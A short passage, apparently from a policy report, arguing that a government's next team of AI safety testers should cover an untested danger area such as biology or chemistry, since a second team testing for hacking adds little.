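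A government that adopts these remedies must still decide where to put its next team of testers. In the example above, the first tester catches 70 of every 100 serious flaws and a second adds at most 21. Unless flaws in one field are far more harmful than in another, a new team will usually do more good by testing for a danger that nobody else is testing for. By the same reasoning, a new American team would add more on biology and chemistry than on hacking, which already has two testing programmes.
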